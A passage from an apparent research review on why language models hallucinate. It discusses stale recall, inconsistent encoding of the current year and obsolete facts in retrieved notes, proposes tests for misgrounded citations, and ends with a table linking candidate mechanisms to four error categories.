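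These confabulations can name real people. In the paper's example, Llama-2 gives the coach of the club NK Lokomotiva as Bilić, presumably the well-known Croatian coach. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about how models invent people or sources.

Its example of stale recall also shows how several causes can combine. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. The model's training data ended in September 2022, before Luis Enrique's appointment, which explains why it did not name him. But Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, well before the data ended, so missing knowledge does not explain why the model named him rather than a more recent coach.

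Models seem to encode the current year inconsistently, rather than encoding a single wrong year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this with questions about when 18 recurring events last took place. No model's answers consistently implied the same year. One of a model's answers might reflect the end of training, while another might be several years older.

Outdated answers can also come from supplied text. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two Qwen models on questions where the supplied notes contained a corrected fact. Replacing an unrelated note with the obsolete version of that fact made both models less accurate, and every answer that changed from right to wrong gave the obsolete value. The models' stored knowledge may have contributed, because the obsolete values often matched real-world facts while the corrections were invented. But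 the researchers kept the correction in place and the total amount of text the same, so the obsolete note clearly mattered.

### Mechanisms and the four categories

None of these intervention studies tests misgrounding. *ReDeEP* measures how a response relates to a supplied document, but not whether a citation points to the right source. Researchers could start by blocking attention to the cited document while a model writes a claim. If the claim stayed the same, the model probably wrote it from memory or from another document and added the citation afterwards. They could then block attention to the claim while the model generated the citation, to see whether the citation depended on the claim's content.

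The table shows the type of evidence linking each of the four categories to the mechanisms these studies suggest. "Intervention" means researchers changed relevant parts of a model and the results support the link, even if they don't prove it. "Indirect" means the support comes from answers, classifiers or related errors. "Conjecture" means the link is plausible but none of these studies tested it, and a dash means the mechanism would not normally produce that category. All the interventions used open models with at most about 13 billion parameters, so the mechanisms may differ in current frontier models.

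| Candidate mechanism | Fabrication | Misgrounding | Context misreading | Outdated fact | One mechanism, several categories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model builds up the subject poorly and nearly guesses | Indirect | Conjecture | – | Conjecture | Possibly |
| A stored association beats the right answer, which the model has also stored | Conjecture | Conjecture | – | Intervention | Possibly |
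| The model loses information from the supplied text | Conjecture | Conjecture | Intervention | Conjecture | Possibly |
| Stored knowledge overrides the supplied text | – | Conjecture | Intervention | Indirect | Yes, when the stored fact is out of date |
| Training ended before the fact changed | – | – | – | Indirect | No |
| An obsolete statement in the supplied text beats a newer one | – | Conjecture | Indirect | Intervention on the text, not the model | Yes, when the answer contradicts the newer statement |
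| **One category, several mechanisms?** | Possibly | Untested | Yes | Yes | |
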